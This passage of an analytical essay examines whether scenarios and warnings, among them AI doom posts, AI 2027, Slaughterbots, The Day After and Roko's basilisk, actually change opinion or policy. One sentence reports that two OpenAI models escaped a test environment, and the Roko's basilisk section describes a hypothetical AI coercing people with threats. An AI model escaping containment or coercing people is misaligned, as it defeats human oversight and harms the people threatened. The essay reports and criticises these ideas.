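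The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which imitated news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Krugman repeats the familiar account that thousands of Americans panicked, but the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only about 2% reported listening to the programme. The comparison may be more apt than Krugman intended, since in both cases it was easier to sell a story about a frightening broadcast than a careful count of the people it scared.

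People treated the memo as a forecast despite its disclaimer. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight that used current economic data. Responding this way was reasonable, because readers of a scenario will want to know how probable it is, whatever its authors intended. The rebuttal also suggests that Citadel thought its clients were taking the memo seriously.

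Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes prediction markets that will count the scenario as having happened if at least three of five conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500, though an ordinary recession could cause either. Unlike share prices, the price of such a bet roughly measures how likely people think the scenario is. But the bets opened after the essay appeared, so they can't show whether the essay changed anyone's mind.

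### A resignation post

In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a few sentences on X. The post had no plot or mathematics. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

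Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares its reach with that of earlier resignation posts.

| Researcher | Left | Complaint | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

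All three wrote the same kind of text, so the form can't explain why Coxon's had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and roughly 100 times as many as Sharma's. Coxon's wording was blunter, but Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, drew no comparable response when he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% after leaving Google in 2023.

Lichtenberg favours timing as the explanation. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them. People already angry with AI companies may be more receptive to warnings that the companies are dangerous. However, much of that anger was about electricity bills, and other things had changed too. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for government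 help to slow development. There are too few resignations to compare to tell which of these changes mattered.

Another possibility is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, and then repeat it themselves. Chance early sharing could start one. As Lichtenberg points out, cascades can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so the size of the audience isn't evidence of whether a warning is true. Lichtenberg is less careful in treating 100 million views as the judgment of 100 million accounts, since one person can view a post several times and many people share posts to mock them.

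Coxon's post also differed from a scenario because it was testimony. A former employee is a good witness to what colleagues believe, and some of them quickly confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and another researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Readers had good reason to become more confident that AI researchers are afraid. But testimony about the researchers' fear helps show whether it is justified only to the extent that their judgement is good.

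Coxon's value as a witness depends on what Coxon could have seen, and there are conflicting accounts of Coxon's career. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at Anthropic, but Coxon's own post describes three years split between Anthropic and OpenAI. Prior (2026), in *Viral AI Doom Post Sparks Market Fear And Regulatory Capture Concerns*, repeats reports that Coxon had spent only about three weeks at Anthropic.

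Sceptics also questioned the motives behind the post. According to Prior, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, found it suspicious that someone who had never posted before could reach so many people. Prior adds that AI safety groups were promoting the post within 15 minutes. That could be a sign of coordination, but it is also an ordinary explanation of how an unknown person found an audience. Coxon told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings advertise the technology's power whether or not anyone intends them to. Coxon's lack of a financial motive doesn't refute this argument, which is about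 the warning's effect.

Politicians certainly noticed the post. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The post's effect on markets is much more doubtful. Prior writes that it "sent a jolt of fear through Wall Street" but reports no fall in any share price.

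*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, finished in early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported on 30 September that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The first survey measured belief and the second measured concern, so the difference between 27% and 73% doesn't show that opinion shifted in response to a scenario.

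YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. There were three years of news between the two polls, so the change can't be attributed to one post.

### Officials who read and watched

In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read AI 2027. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo shortly before. Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

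No policy change can be traced to the scenario. In February, before it was published, Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In July the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. Vance's answer to Douthat shows that he had considered the scenario's central dilemma, but rivalry with China was already a standard reason for not slowing down. Readers can take a scenario seriously and still find support in it for a view they already hold, as Scurich and Shniderman's participants did with neuroscience.

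The 2011 film *Contagion* is more likely to have influenced a decision. It follows a deadly virus around the world and ends with the authorities drawing lots to decide who gets the vaccine first. In early 2021 British newspapers reported that the film had shaped the country's vaccine orders. When the radio station LBC asked the health secretary, Matt Hancock, about this, he said that the film was not his main source of advice, but that he had learned from it that the worst moment comes after a vaccine exists, when people fight over who should have it. He said he had therefore insisted on ordering enough for every adult and on deciding early who would have priority.

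This is the minister's own account, given when the vaccine programme was going well, and he had reason to emphasise his foresight. A more ordinary explanation for the orders is that a government taskforce bought more than 350 million doses from seven developers because nobody knew which vaccines would work. Even if Hancock's account is right, the film drew his attention to a later problem that he might have neglected. It didn't persuade him that a pandemic was likely, since one had already begun. Drawing attention to a problem is a more modest effect than convincing someone of a risk, and probably a more realistic one to expect from fiction.

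### Killer robots

Before running the killer-robot survey experiment, Charli Carpenter interviewed people in the movement against autonomous weapons and concluded, in research published in 2016, that science fiction had not caused their views. Many of them had come from earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs, which gave them a reason unrelated to films for opposing a new kind of weapon.

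Science fiction made it easier for divided groups to talk to each other. A diplomat, a roboticist and a human-rights lawyer may share little technical vocabulary, but they have probably all heard of the *Terminator*. The experiments on individual readers could not have detected this effect on conversation. Interviews have a weakness here, though, because campaigners accused of relying on science fiction have a motive to deny its influence.

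In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, who supported a ban on autonomous weapons, released *Slaughterbots*, a science fiction film of about eight minutes. It begins with a salesman demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive into the person's skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end and says that the film is more than speculation, because the weapons it shows combine technologies that already exist.

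The military analyst Paul Scharre replied in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that the film hid several doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones, that terrorists would get hold of large numbers of them, and that nobody would have worked out a defence. Russell and his colleagues published a reply defending the scenario. The dispute resembled the one over Turner's theorems, since both sides accepted that the parts existed but disagreed about the steps from there to a massacre.

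Millions of people watched *Slaughterbots*, and campaigners showed it to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva. Formal talks on autonomous weapons opened there the same week. That timing reflects the campaigners' skill at publicity rather than the film's influence on governments, which had agreed in December 2016, almost a year before the film came out, to hold the talks.

### Nuclear war on television

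On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, ABC's film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of the survivors. In contrast to Citrini's disclaimer, the film ended with an on-screen warning that a real attack would probably be worse than what viewers had just seen.

ABC had announced the date of the broadcast, so researchers could survey people before and after it. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University did so by telephone and reported in *Before and After The Day After* (1986) that Americans' opinions about nuclear war had hardly changed. Many commentators had expected a surge of support for disarmament.

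One reason may be that viewers already knew nuclear war would be dreadful. The film made it easier to picture but gave them little new information about how likely a war was or which policy would prevent one. Weeks of publicity may also have changed some opinions before the first survey. ABC followed the film that night with a discussion in which Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan, Robert McNamara and others disagreed about what to do, so the second survey measured the combined effect of the film and the discussion.

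President Reagan saw the film in October 1983, before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Reagan had already disliked nuclear weapons for years when he saw the film, and the treaty became possible only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The diary entry is good evidence of Reagan's mood that evening, but weak evidence for the connection that the film's admirers like to draw between it and the treaty.

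### Cyber-catastrophes

The communication scholar Sean Lawson has studied how American officials and journalists describe attacks on computer networks. Many use what Lawson calls cyber-doom scenarios, in which hackers shut down electricity, banking and transport at once and society collapses. Lawson observes that news media tend to treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

In February 2010, a Washington think tank ran an exercise called Cyber ShockWave. Former senior officials played members of the government in a scenario in which malicious software spread through mobile phones and the power failed across the eastern United States. CNN filmed the exercise and broadcast it under the title *We Were Warned*. It revealed real uncertainty among the players about what legal powers the government would have. But the organisers had written the power cut into the script, so it was not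 evidence that the real power grid was at risk.

Once such a story has been on the news, an official can point to public concern about it, and the next report can quote the official. Each step seems to add support, although nobody has learned anything new about hackers. This resembles an availability cascade that starts with an invented event.

Lawson checked the scenarios against history. Research on blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities in the Second World War shows that people seldom panic and that societies are hard to break. The one weakness of this argument is that outside help was available in past disasters, but might not be after an attack on a whole country. Later events have fit Lawson's view better than the scriptwriters'. In December 2015 hackers proved that such attacks are possible by cutting off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers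 restored the supply within hours.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko published a post on LessWrong that became famous partly because the forum's founder, Yudkowsky, removed it. The argument drew on decision theory, the study of rational choice. A future AI that wanted to have come into existence as early as possible couldn't send threats into the past, but people today might predict how it would behave. If they predicted that it would punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help to build it, they would have a reason to help. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore carry out such punishments, and that just reading the argument could put someone at risk. Readers later called the idea Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills people who look at it.

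The argument depends on several assumptions. Punishing people once the AI exists can't make it exist any sooner, so it must be an agent that carries out threats even after they have stopped being useful. It must also be able to work out what particular people knew and did long ago, and those people must be willing to give in to threats. An AI gains nothing by threatening people who ignore such threats, so a policy of ignoring them removes most of its reason to make any.

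Yudkowsky deleted the post with an angry comment and banned discussion of the subject for several years. Many outsiders concluded that the forum's founder must have thought the argument was sound. Yudkowsky later denied this and explained that people who believe they have found an idea that harms its readers should not publish it. If so, he would have deleted the post whether the argument was good or bad, and the deletion should not have made anyone more confident in the argument.

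The ban was more newsworthy than the post. In 2014 *Slate* called the thought experiment "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and people who would never have opened a technical forum discussed it. The unfamiliar decision theory may have impressed some of them, as in Sperber's guru effect. But the name is also memorable, the idea resembles older stories about hell, and forbidden texts attract attention whatever they contain. There are anecdotes about distressed readers, but no survey of how many people believed the argument before or after the ban, so the influence of its form can't be separated from that of the censorship.

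### Scenarios that nobody noticed

Journalists wrote about all these cases because they were unusual. They don't write about scenarios that a few people read and forgot, so a collection of famous examples can be badly misleading about what works.

Suppose authors publish 900 warnings as stories and 100 as plain reports. If 1% of the stories and 3% of the reports become famous, the result is nine famous stories and three famous reports. Someone who looked only at the famous ones would conclude that stories work best, although a report was three times as likely to become famous. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would have to start with everything published in a given period, such as every AI scenario posted on certain sites in 2025, and find out what happened to each.

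The resignation posts come closest to such a comparison, because Lichtenberg counted the views of the less successful ones. Kokotajlo's contest also suggests that scenarios usually remain obscure. Its entries had the same form as AI 2027 and were linked from the start to a famous project, but hardly anyone has heard of them.
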